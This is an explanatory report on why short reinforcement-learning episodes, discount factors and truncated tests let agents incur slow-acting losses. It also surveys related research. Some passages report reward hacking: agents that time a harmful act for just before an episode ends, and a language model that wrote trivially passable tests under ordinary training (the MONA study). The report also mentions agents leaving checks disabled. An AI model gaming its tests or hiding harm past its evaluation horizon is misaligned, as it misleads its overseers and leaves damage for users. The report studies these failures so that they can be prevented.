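# Slow-acting strategies and failures that short training episodes and short tests miss

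## How agents are trained and tested in episodes, and what slow-acting means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. In each situation, called a state, the agent takes an action and receives a new state and a number called the reward, and the loop repeats. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward may be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

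What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. From step $t$ it is

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_{T-1},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the step at which the experience ends. (Many systems also shrink each later reward by a discount factor, a subject for the next section.) Because later rewards count, a chess program can learn to give up a piece now for a win forty moves later. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come from a given state, which gives them a verdict on a position long before the game is over. The sum has a last term, however. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the return from step $T$ onward to zero by definition, so whatever happens in the world after that step adds nothing.

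An episode runs from a starting state to step $T$. The training software then resets the environment, and only what the policy has learned carries over to the next episode. Some episodes end because the situation has ended, as at checkmate. Others stop at a time or length limit although the situation could have continued, which is called truncation. Running a warehouse has no natural last step, and *Reinforcement Learning* treats such work as a separate kind of problem, the continual task.

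The word "episode" can mean two things. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, a natural-seeming unit such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, from the "incentivized" episode, the span of time over which an action's consequences can affect the updates to the policy. If those updates depend only on the ten minutes after an action, a consequence in the eleventh minute cannot shape the policy directly, whatever unit the developers call an episode. The two spans often coincide, but confirming that they do requires checking the details of the training process.

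### Opponents, human ratings and language-model agents

An agent learning a game needs an opponent, and the most convenient one is itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. OpenAI Five, an agent for the team video game Dota 2, learned this way without records of human games. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anything else. Self-play provides opponents of about the right strength for as long as there is money for computing, but they use only strategies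 that the agent and its past versions have found.

Developers train chat models by having annotators compare answers to the same prompt, fitting a second network (the reward model) to those preferences, and adjusting the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this differs from the usual reinforcement learning loop in three ways: one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, the whole answer gets a single score, and the answer does not determine the next prompt, so a bad answer cannot make a later state worse. Developers can treat a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, but this is not the standard method.

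A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. It might run a command, read the error message, edit a file and run the command again. The harness is the software around the model, including its control loop, memory files and rules for retrying. Episodes for such agents again have many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change from a single-step problem, with $T = 1$, to a many-step problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent receives a reward for completing the task, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress along the way, and zero otherwise.

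Tests of agents work in much the same way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The test software puts the agent in a fresh environment, lets it work until it stops or reaches a limit, and scores the result. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, observe that most benchmarks emphasize success at the end. This scoring can miss harm done along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports between 3 and 14 runs that counted as solved although the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action. The scoring can also miss harm that comes afterwards, because the reset clears whatever the agent left behind. A test's evaluation horizon is the length of time, or number of steps, over which it observes the agent.

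### What makes a loss slow-acting

In this report, a slow-acting loss is one in which each step adds little compared with ordinary variation, the total is large, and the easy remedies are gone by the time the harm is noticeable.

Suppose a shop loses 0.1% of its trade every day, while its daily takings vary by 5% either way for reasons nobody can trace. The loss is too small to notice from one day to the next, but after a year the shop has lost about 31% of its trade ($0.999^{365} \approx 0.69$). This meets the conditions on size, but the loss is slow-acting in the full sense only if it is also hard to reverse. It qualifies if the customers have signed contracts with a competitor, but not if the owner can win them all back with a week of better service. The damage comes from a long onset delay, which is the time between a decision and the first measurable sign of the harm it does, because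 the harm becomes harder to repair during that time.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) addresses a related problem, arguing that an early irreversible action can limit the corrections that remain open to an agent for the rest of a task. Its examples are single acts: deleting a record, sending a message and committing a payment. In a slow-acting loss, every step may be reversible when the agent takes it, even though the accumulated loss is not. A rule that made agents pause before irreversible actions would therefore catch the deletion but miss the slow loss.

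Slow-acting strategies and slow-acting failures also differ in who causes them. An opponent carries out a slow-acting strategy and can choose each move to look harmless, while a slow-acting failure comes from the agent's own habits or neglected chores, without anyone intending it. An opponent who has found a weakness can exploit it in every game, even if it would almost never matter by chance. The two problems probably need different remedies, since practice against patient opponents might teach an agent to resist encirclement but still leave it careless about its own stock.

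*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes a similar category in its taxonomy of failures in everyday use. Its "over time" stage covers failures that emerge through prolonged interaction and are rarely visible in a single exchange, such as a permission that stays in force after the conditions for which the user granted it have changed. This category is wider than the one defined above because it includes failures whose harm does not build up gradually. A stale permission is a constant risk, but it may do no harm for two years and then cause severe harm in an afternoon.

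### Four things that look similar

Much agent training uses one reward per episode. In the tasks that *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) covers, the reward comes at the end and only for success. Every attempt therefore gets feedback by the end of the episode, but a weak agent may never succeed and so has nothing to learn from. Rare rewards and slow-acting losses share the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions caused a later reward or loss.

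**Independent errors that multiply.** If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one wrong step ruins the task, then it finishes 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Wang and colleagues have compounding of this sort in mind when they describe agents that go from reliable work on short tasks to near-systematic failure on long ones. It is a serious problem, but a short test can measure it. Ten-step runs would succeed about 90% of the time, and $0.904^{10}$ gives back the 0.37. With a slow-acting loss the sum goes wrong, because every ten-step stretch passes and the product predicts success. (Comparisons of long tasks with matched short stages build on this difference.)

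Real errors are seldom independent, which makes it harder to distinguish slow-acting failures from ordinary mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that an agent typically makes a first mistake, rarely notices it and usually fails to recover. In 1,122 runs, reasoning and planning faults made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while action faults made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Language models classified the mistakes, though two independent judges agreed reasonably well. The figures suggest that many visible mistakes result from an earlier flaw in the plan. Such a cascade is slow-acting if the flaw was minor when it occurred, but often it was probably an ordinary mistake that a careful reviewer would have caught immediately.

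In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler in which a language model does the buying for 90 days. In some runs, the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable, with late and cancelled deliveries jumping for orders placed from day 21 onward. A two-week test would miss this change, but arriving late is not enough to make a harm slow-acting. Nothing builds up during those two weeks, the buyer's decisions don't cause the change, and the delivery records show it once it happens.

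A long task does not necessarily contain slow-acting losses. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the common term "long-horizon" to describe the number of sequential decisions a task requires. Wang and colleagues count the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, which is eight for finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones under $200. On this count, a simple job does not become a long task because an agent fumbles through fifty actions. Checking a thousand invoices is a long task, but a mistake on one invoice affects only that invoice, and someone can correct it without touching the other 999. A slow-acting loss can come from very few decisions, such as one ordering rule that the agent sets on the first day and never reviews. An agent's record on long tasks is evidence about slow-acting losses only to the extent that the tasks contain some.

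### Three hard cases

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes", is permanently safe. Suppose an attacker surrounds a large group from a distance. Each move closes one way out or takes away a little room, and also does something useful elsewhere on the board. For most of this time the defender could secure the group with a single move, but once the attacker has completely surrounded it, no move can save it.

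The encirclement causes a large total loss that can no longer be remedied, but it fits badly with the condition on small steps. Under perfect play every Go position has an exact value, which can hold steady as long as one defensive move would still save the group, then drop sharply when the defender plays somewhere else. By that measure the loss is a single large blunder, and it is gradual only in what the player can see at the time. "Loss" in the definition therefore has to mean the loss as it appears to the agent or the tester at each step, not the loss that perfect calculation would reveal. This makes the label depend on the observer, because an encirclement that a weak player notices too late may be obvious to a strong one twenty moves earlier. That seems acceptable, since the concern is with harm that agents and their testers fail to see.

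The standard commercial example is a customer who quietly orders less. In SMB Bench, if the wholesaler's deliveries to restaurants and caterers fall 10% short for three weeks, it loses two-thirds of those customers' volume. The wholesaler pays compensation of only 5% of the value of the missing goods, or half a percent of the order, so each short delivery looks cheap. Losses from empty shelves are harder to see, because the sales log has no entry for a shopper who found nothing and left.

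It is harder to tell whether the condition about remedies holds. One model in the study had bought protection against shortages for two customers on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the four others, whose orders had fallen by 40% to 50%, and extended the protection to everybody. So an attentive buyer could see the effect within ten days and still act on it, although covering a shortage at the last minute costs about two and a half times the wholesale price. In its notes, the model described the fall in orders as permanent, but ten days of records can't establish that. All three conditions hold unless orders recover soon after full deliveries resume, in which case the loss is gradual but can still be remedied late.

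The remaining case comes from software. *SlopCodeBench* is a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own earlier programs. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules throughout the program can pass the first stage's tests just as well as one that keeps them in a single replaceable part, but it has more code to change when the new languages are added. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) note that the share of tests a program passes can stay stable while the code gets harder to extend.

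A programmer or an agent can always fix tangled code by rewriting the program from scratch. But a rewrite takes more work as the program grows, and it seems reasonable to count a remedy as gone once it takes many times the work it would have taken at the outset. Tangled code is harmless if nobody ever extends it, so inspecting the code alone can't show whether a shortcut is a slow-acting failure. The same shortcut is sensible in a script for one afternoon and a slow-acting failure in a product that a company will maintain for ten years.

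### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the worry about short training episodes and short tests comes down to four claims.

1. Training gives weight only to consequences within some horizon.
2. Some serious harm falls outside it.
3. Nothing else, such as general knowledge or planning, supplies the missing caution.
4. Tests have similar horizons and so do not reveal the gap.

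If all four premises are true, agents are vulnerable to slow-acting strategies and prone to slow-acting failures, and their test results don't reveal this. If only premise 4 is false, agents still have these weaknesses, but testers can find them.

Several mechanisms could limit the horizon in premise 1, and people often confuse them. A discount factor can shrink a late loss to almost nothing. The episode can end before the loss occurs. Or the loss can occur in time and count in full, but the learning algorithm fails to connect it with the decision that caused it. The agent may also never have faced an opponent that played a slow strategy, in which case it had no such defeat to learn from, however far ahead its training counted rewards. Each of these problems would need a different fix. Longer episodes, for example, would not supply the missing opponents.

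Premise 2 is a claim about the world. *the scale problem in ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the basic idea using a model that learns from episodes of a fixed length. Some effects are negligible over that length but important over much longer times. According to the post, fifteen seconds of experience may be enough to learn how objects collide, but it tells a model very little about how people organise in long-term politics. How much harm of this kind occurs in the jobs people actually give to agents is a separate question that requires evidence.

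Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. A language model has read about sieges, bankruptcies and neglected software, and it doesn't need to live through them to know how they go. A commenter under the same post similarly replied that a capable AI could learn about political change from a history book, without years of personal experience. Carlsmith describes another route, in which a supervisor who is good at predicting consequences can reward an action during training for the profit it is likely to bring in five years. Long-term effects then shape the policy even though the episode is short. Whether either route works well enough depends on what agents do with such knowledge when acting against it would save a little each day.

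Premise 4 is about tests, and it needs separate evidence because testers can watch an agent for longer than its training episodes lasted. The next sections examine the premises in turn, starting with how much weight training gives to later losses.

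## Discounting: how much weight training gives to later losses

The return in the previous section counts every reward in full, however late it arrives. Many training systems instead multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a loss 10 steps away keeps about 90% of its weight, a loss 100 steps away 37%, and a loss 1,000 steps away 0.004%. The agent may well incur that last loss during training, but it barely affects the training signal for the decision made 1,000 steps earlier. Setting γ = 1, as is common for language models, removes discounting, so only the length of the episode limits how late a loss can count.

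The usual summary of γ is the effective horizon, which is the sum of all the weights, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The name suggests a cut-off, but about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the horizon. The half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half, is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma},$$

or 69 steps for γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1 the half-life is about 0.7 of the effective horizon, so it matters which of the two a developer is quoting.

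The horizon in real time is $H = T_{\text{step}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $T_{\text{step}}$ is the duration of a step and γ is the discount factor. With the same γ of 0.99, a game-playing agent that acts every 0.133 seconds has a horizon of about 13 seconds, while a purchasing agent that places one order a day has a horizon of 100 days.

### Losses that a discounted agent should accept

Suppose an action gains 1 now and costs $L$ after $n$ steps. An agent that maximises the discounted return takes the action whenever $\gamma^n L < 1$, which means whenever

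$$n > \frac{\ln L}{-\ln \gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, a loss of $L = 100$ that is more than about 458 steps away counts for less than 1 in the discounted return. Accepting that loss for an immediate gain of 1 is therefore correct by the agent's own objective, even if the agent foresees the loss perfectly. Better knowledge of the world would prevent this choice only if something other than the discounted return also shaped what the agent does.

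The outcome is worse if the agent gets the same offer at every step, with each loss arriving 500 steps later. From step 500 onward, the agent gains 1 and loses 100 at every step. It keeps accepting because each new offer is still worth $1 - 0.99^{500} \times 100 \approx 0.34$, and refusing the next one would not cancel the losses from earlier decisions.

Discounting can also understate a loss that starts immediately but continues for a long time. Suppose an action gains 1 and then loses 0.01 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted loss is $0.01 \times \gamma/(1-\gamma) = 0.99$, which is less than the gain, so the agent takes the action. After 10,000 steps, the losses total 100. Discounting gives them roughly the weight they would have if they stopped after 100 steps. This steady loss is closer to the slow-acting losses defined earlier than a single late loss is.

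Lengthening an agent's horizon only partway can make its choices worse. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example with two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its value is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. An agent with γ = 0.1 goes left because the 50 is heavily discounted, and an agent with γ = 0.9 goes left because the later loss cancels most of the gain. Between about 0.28 and 0.72, the agent goes right because the loss is discounted enough to leave the right branch worth more than 10.

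### OpenAI Five's horizon

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, is a good historical case because OpenAI varied its settings and published them. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. With steps of 0.133 seconds, this lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes. For comparison, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, was half a second.

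Twenty minutes is about four half-lives under the later setting, so an event twenty minutes away keeps about 1/16 of its weight. Under the earlier setting, it keeps less than 1/50,000,000. The table applies the formulas above to these two settings and two from later experiments.

| Setting | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Delay beyond which a loss of 100 is worth a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
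| 2018, start | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 2018, end | 0.9997 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 2019 horizon experiment, start | 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reward for winning or losing only | 0.99996 | 55 minutes | 38 minutes | over 4 hours |

A game lasts about 45 minutes, so under the first setting an agent could increase its discounted return by taking a tiny gain in the opening that ruins its late game.

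*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and resumed its training with several different horizons. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. One copy kept the 180-second horizon, which separates the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of extra training. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest values they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank at the longer horizons. They concluded that their training could assign credit accurately over those spans.

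This is fairly strong evidence that longer horizons are usable in practice. An event 20 minutes away keeps about 19% of its weight at a 12-minute horizon, compared with roughly 0.1% at a 180-second horizon. But the opponent was the earlier agent, which had learned from the same kind of self-play with a shorter horizon and was not especially good at slow strategies. A higher win rate against it could come from better planning over five minutes, which would not show whether the new agent can handle a plan that takes half an hour to mature. OpenAI Five's defeats by human teams, discussed in a later section, are more direct evidence on that question.

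OpenAI raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds in the original training run, but a second run, called Rerun, had reached only 360 seconds when it was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The paper lists the further increase to 840 among the changes that proved unimportant. The two runs also differed in many other ways, since the original had gone through ten months of changes to the game and the network. The opponent was again an agent from the same family, so the result shows only that beating OpenAI Five does not require a horizon of 14 minutes.

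### Why designers choose short horizons

Even if a longer horizon wins more games, a shorter one can make learning more stable. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard algorithms typically fix γ at 0.99 or 0.995, and that γ both defines the agent's goal and dampens errors in its estimates of the future. When the real goal is an undiscounted total, setting γ below 1 makes those estimates less noisy, but they systematically give too little weight to later events. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise observes that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with a lower γ, even when the goal involves no discounting.

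Noise is part of the problem. A return summed over 1,000 steps includes the effects of chance events and later decisions, which make the effect of one early action hard to detect.

A lower γ makes an agent neglect distant losses, but it also reduces the errors its value function picks up from later estimates. Many algorithms use bootstrapping, which trains the estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state, instead of waiting for the full return. An error in a later estimate therefore spreads backwards, shrinking by a factor γ at each step. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, calculate that the effect of a change in an estimate 32 steps away is 21.1 times smaller at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99.

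In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used a simulated combination lock to isolate the accumulation of errors. The agent must choose the right one of two actions in every state, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. The recorded data covered the whole lock, and γ was 1. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, an algorithm that bootstrapped at every step deteriorated faster than one that bootstrapped every 64 steps. Their remedy, "reducing the horizon", shortens the chain of estimates without changing the weight of later rewards, so it need not make an agent short-sighted.

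Limited data is another reason to use a lower γ. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty that discourages the model from fitting noise in its data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a compatible result for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The best γ is lower when the dataset is smaller or covers less of the problem, although lowering γ also biases the choice of policy.

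Sometimes the rewards themselves favour a short horizon. SafeLife, a grid game by Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, pays the agent for building patterns and takes the points back if the patterns later fall apart. With a large γ the gains and the later losses tend to cancel, which makes it hard for the agent to discover anything worth doing. With a small γ the agent ignores later losses but guards so anxiously against immediate ones that it often gets stuck. Wainwright and Eckersley settled on γ = 0.97, a horizon of 33 steps in levels that could run to 1,000, and found performance sensitive to the choice, especially early in training. (SafeLife also measures damage to neutral patterns, for which the agent loses no points. No value of γ would teach it to avoid that damage, because there is no loss in the reward to discount.)

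*Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from a search for promising materials. At γ = 0.99, all three algorithms performed close to random choice, so the main experiments used γ = 0. An approximate analysis in the paper treats each reward as the improvement over the previous choice. A good choice then raises the baseline for the next one, and the useful part of the learning signal shrinks to $1-\gamma$ of its size, or one hundredth at γ = 0.99. The paper states that its runs do not establish this as the cause.

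How much a short horizon hurts performance depends on the task, and its effect can be hard to separate from other problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a setting of a search algorithm while it ran. At γ = 0.99 the horizon was 100 steps, but on medium-sized problems an episode under a good policy lasted about 150. Raising γ to 1 helped DDQN, a method that learns the value of each action. On the largest problems, the running time per unit of problem size fell from 8.6 to 6.0, better than the 6.3 of a policy derived from theory, though DDQN's learning remained rather unstable. PPO, another learning method, showed little reliable improvement. The variance of its returns stayed at around 20 with γ = 0.99 but grew steeply without discounting.

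The short horizon was evidently not an absolute barrier. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the reward to encourage exploration, DDQN also reached 6.0 on the largest problems with γ = 0.99, and raising γ under that reward made DDQN worse. OpenAI's success with PPO over much longer spans suggests that the variance also depends partly on how much data each update uses, since its system averaged each update over roughly a million steps or more.

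Designers can also get some of the stability without changing the agent's goal. Che and colleagues trained three auxiliary networks with horizons of 4, 12 and 35 steps and fed what those networks learned into a fourth. The fourth network alone chose the actions, and it kept its horizon of 100 steps. This improved the typical result on 40 of 57 Atari video games, but it doesn't help the agent account for losses well beyond 100 steps.

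### Bringing distant outcomes near

A short horizon may not matter if an earlier result is a good proxy for the distant outcome. Chess players avoid losing a queen without calculating all the way to checkmate. OpenAI Five received rewards for gold, experience, kills and destroyed buildings as well as for winning. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a victory 45 minutes away has a weight of about 0.0000003 at the start of the game, so OpenAI Five must have learned the opening almost entirely from these intermediate rewards.

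OpenAI ran a smaller experiment without intermediate rewards, using only a reward for winning or losing and a horizon of about an hour. The agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, so a long horizon can partly replace intermediate rewards, but the agent needed far more experience than the version that had them. The researchers watched its games and thought it coordinated fights well near the end but played less effectively at the beginning, where decisions are furthest from the only reward.

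Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the idea. Let $h(s')$ be a prior estimate of the long-term prospects of the next state $s'$. They train the agent with a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\gamma\, h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma,$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original problem. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on $h$ for everything later. If $h$ is exactly right, such an agent acts as well as one that plans over the full horizon.

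The source of the estimate $h$ matters. In a ten-state example, Cheng and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 and got a short-sighted policy that missed the best route. When they used that policy's value function as $h$, with λ = 0.5, the agent still missed the route. A random policy earned less from the starting state, but its value function worked much better as $h$ because its values rose in the same direction as the true ones. So the values in $h$ can be quite inaccurate as long as they rank situations correctly by their long-term prospects.

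Discounting also limits what an agent's ordinary value function can do. Even a perfect value function for γ = 0.99 gives a loss 1,000 steps away a weight of only 0.004%. It makes the discounted return easier to estimate but doesn't give later rewards more weight. Potential-based reward shaping, a popular technique that adds $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward, has the same limitation. As Cheng and colleagues explain, it leaves the ranking of policies under the original discount unchanged, which is normally its appeal. If that ranking favours a policy that makes a small gain now and causes a large loss later, the ranking with shaping will favour it too.

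The estimate of an action's later usefulness can instead come from a person or another model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) optimises each action for its immediate reward, the equivalent of γ = 0, and adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. This is meant to improve safety, because an agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no incentive to spend several steps setting up a way to cheat. In one test, a language model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivial to pass, while training with MONA led it to write better programs.

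The arrangement guards against slow-acting losses only as far as the overseer can foresee them. Farquhar and colleagues exclude an action's actual consequences from the overseer's judgment, because including them would restore the agent's incentive to manipulate them. An overseer who does not realise that short deliveries drive customers away will approve of short deliveries, and a later fall in orders will not correct the agent. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent will also miss good strategies that the overseer cannot understand.

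*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering γ is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse. Intermediate signals make it feasible, but they may miss a slow-acting strategy. An opponent in Dota 2 could concede gold and buildings while preparing a decisive late attack. The agent's running score would look healthy throughout, but a useful value estimate would have to fall. To learn that, the agent would need either games in which such preparation led to a defeat that still carried weight after discounting over the delay, or guidance from someone who already understood the threat.

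## Episode length: consequences that arrive after the episode ends

Even without discounting, an agent receives no reward after its episode ends. This is harmless when the task itself is over, as in chess at checkmate, but it can matter a great deal when the training software cuts the episode short, which is called truncation. For example, a simulated robot stopped after 1,000 steps might otherwise have walked on for hours or fallen over at step 1,001, and the learning algorithm has to assign some value to the missing steps.

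### Two targets for the last step

In algorithms that bootstrap, this assumption is explicit. After a step that yields reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they train the value estimate for the previous state towards one of two targets:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the situation has ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{if it could have continued} \end{cases}$$

Here $V(s')$ is the agent's estimate of the return still to come from the new state. With the first target, the agent learns that no further reward follows, while the second uses the estimate in place of the rewards from the missing steps. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) called it a common mistake to use the first target at a time limit when the real task has no such limit.

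Their simplest demonstration is a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and an episode stops after three steps or at a goal. The agent starts in a random cell. When the algorithm treated the time limit as a true end, the agent learned to head for the nearer goal. When the algorithm instead used $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the learning target at the limit, the agent learned to head for the 50. Three-step episodes were enough because those that began near the 50 established the value of the cells around it, and those that began further away built on those values.

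The size of the error follows from a formula that Pardo and colleagues give. The first agent can't see how much time is left, and away from the goals about a third of its moves are the last of their episode, so a third of the time it learns from a penalty of 1 with nothing after it. This in effect multiplies γ by two thirds, which makes the agent more short-sighted than its designers intended. With γ = 0.99, heading for the goal worth 50 is then worth about 31 from two moves away, 20 from three and 12 from four. Without the time limit, the values would be about 48, 46 and 45. If the agent is next to the goal worth 20 and four moves from the goal worth 50, taking the 20 is worth 19 after the penalty for the move. The first agent therefore takes the 20, while the second heads for the 50.

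An agent that can observe the time can learn a worse strategy, which is to delay a harmful action until the episode is about to end. In another toy problem, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but jumping lands it in a trap with a penalty of 1 at every later step. The agent learns to wait until the final step and then jump, so it collects the reward and the episode ends before the first penalty. This policy is optimal if the task really ends there, but if the task continues, the agent keeps accumulating penalties.

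The same thing happened in Hopper, a simulation in which a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Their other results show that short episodes don't necessarily produce short-sighted agents, as long as the value function can estimate the rewards that would come after the episode ends. With the second training target at the time limit, an agent trained on Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In another task, agents had to push a cube to one location after another. They trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually just long enough to reach one location, and were tested for 1,000 steps.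 The agent trained with the second target reached far more locations than the agent trained with the first.

Hopping is a favourable case, however, because a robot that has hopped for an hour is in much the same state as one that has hopped for ten seconds. A value function trained on the early states therefore works for the late ones. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions. They also note that an agent that always starts from the same place may never explore the whole problem in a short episode, so they recommend varying the starting states.

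When losses are slow-acting, late states differ from early ones. A wholesaler that has disappointed its customers for six months is in a state that two-week episodes never reach if each begins with a new business. Starting some episodes in the sixth month would cover such states, but $V(s')$ would still have to reflect the damage at the end of the second week. If the simulation hides the customers' goodwill and their orders haven't fallen yet, a careful wholesaler and a careless one look the same at the cut-off and get the same estimate.

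In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) let episodes run past the usual limit when collecting experience for an initial value function. They extend each episode until the rewards left out can total no more than a chosen tolerance. With γ = 0.99, about 460 extra steps capture all but 1% of the largest possible return. This guarantee depends on discounting, which makes distant rewards negligible, so no finite extension can provide it at γ = 1.

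### What a reset erases

The next episode starts from a fresh state, so damage lowers the agent's reward only through effects that occur before the reset. A purchasing agent that lets its shelves run down in the last week saves the price of the final orders, and the next episode starts with full shelves and simulated customers who have their original goodwill. A coding agent may leave behind temporary files, a disabled check or an undocumented change, all of which disappear when the training software deletes the workspace.

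Loss of trust can also affect an assistant after an episode ends. A person who has caught an assistant in two false statements will check the third. In training, though, the user typically doesn't remember earlier conversations, so the assistant doesn't have to work with someone it misled in one of them.

How much an act hurts an agent's results also depends on when in the episode it happens. In a 30-day episode, neglecting the stock on day 3 leaves 27 days in which sales can suffer, while neglecting it on day 28 leaves only two. An agent that can tell the date therefore has a reason to be careful early and careless late, and it is hard to predict which habit it would follow in a real job that has no day 30. An agent that can't tell the date will learn a compromise between the two, which is too careless for a business that keeps running.

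Designers can fix part of this by scoring the state in which the agent leaves things. They might credit leftover stock at its purchase price or deduct points for a disabled check. This hand-written score substitutes for $V(s')$, but it covers only the items the designer thought to list. Stock is easy to count, but a customer's declining patience is much harder to measure, and assets of that kind tend to be lost slowly.

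### Limits in training language-model agents

For language-model agents, the end of the episode matters more than discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. The reward is typically a single score at the end, so without discounting, every earlier step has a return equal to that score, however long the run was.

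Some methods for agents are exceptions and use γ = 0.95 per turn, where a turn is one action by the model. *ProCredit* (2026) compared this setting with γ = 1 in models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, and removing the discount raised the task-completion score by about 3, 10 and 13 points, respectively. The discount had acted as a "length tax". When the only reward comes at the end, a turn earns less credit in a long run than at the same position in a short one, so the model learns to use fewer turns. Compared with a standard undiscounted method, the discounted runs were 9% shorter for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the middle one. The discount presumably discourages checking and repair too, although *ProCredit* does not measure that separately.

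Developers also cap the length of a run in both turns and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding agents on runs of up to 72 turns and 61,440 tokens. This was research on a model with 32 billion parameters, and the largest developers may well use longer runs.

Training methods differ in how they score runs that reach the cap. In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, a run that solves its task but hits a limit earns 0.5 instead of the full reward, and an unsolved run earns zero. Yang and colleagues describe a method that gives zero to any answer longer than the cut-off and lowers the cut-off as training proceeds. The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ is mostly unavailable here, because the dominant methods for language models learn from complete returns and have no value function. Developers therefore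 treat the limit as a true end, which is reasonable when the agent really must finish the task within a budget.

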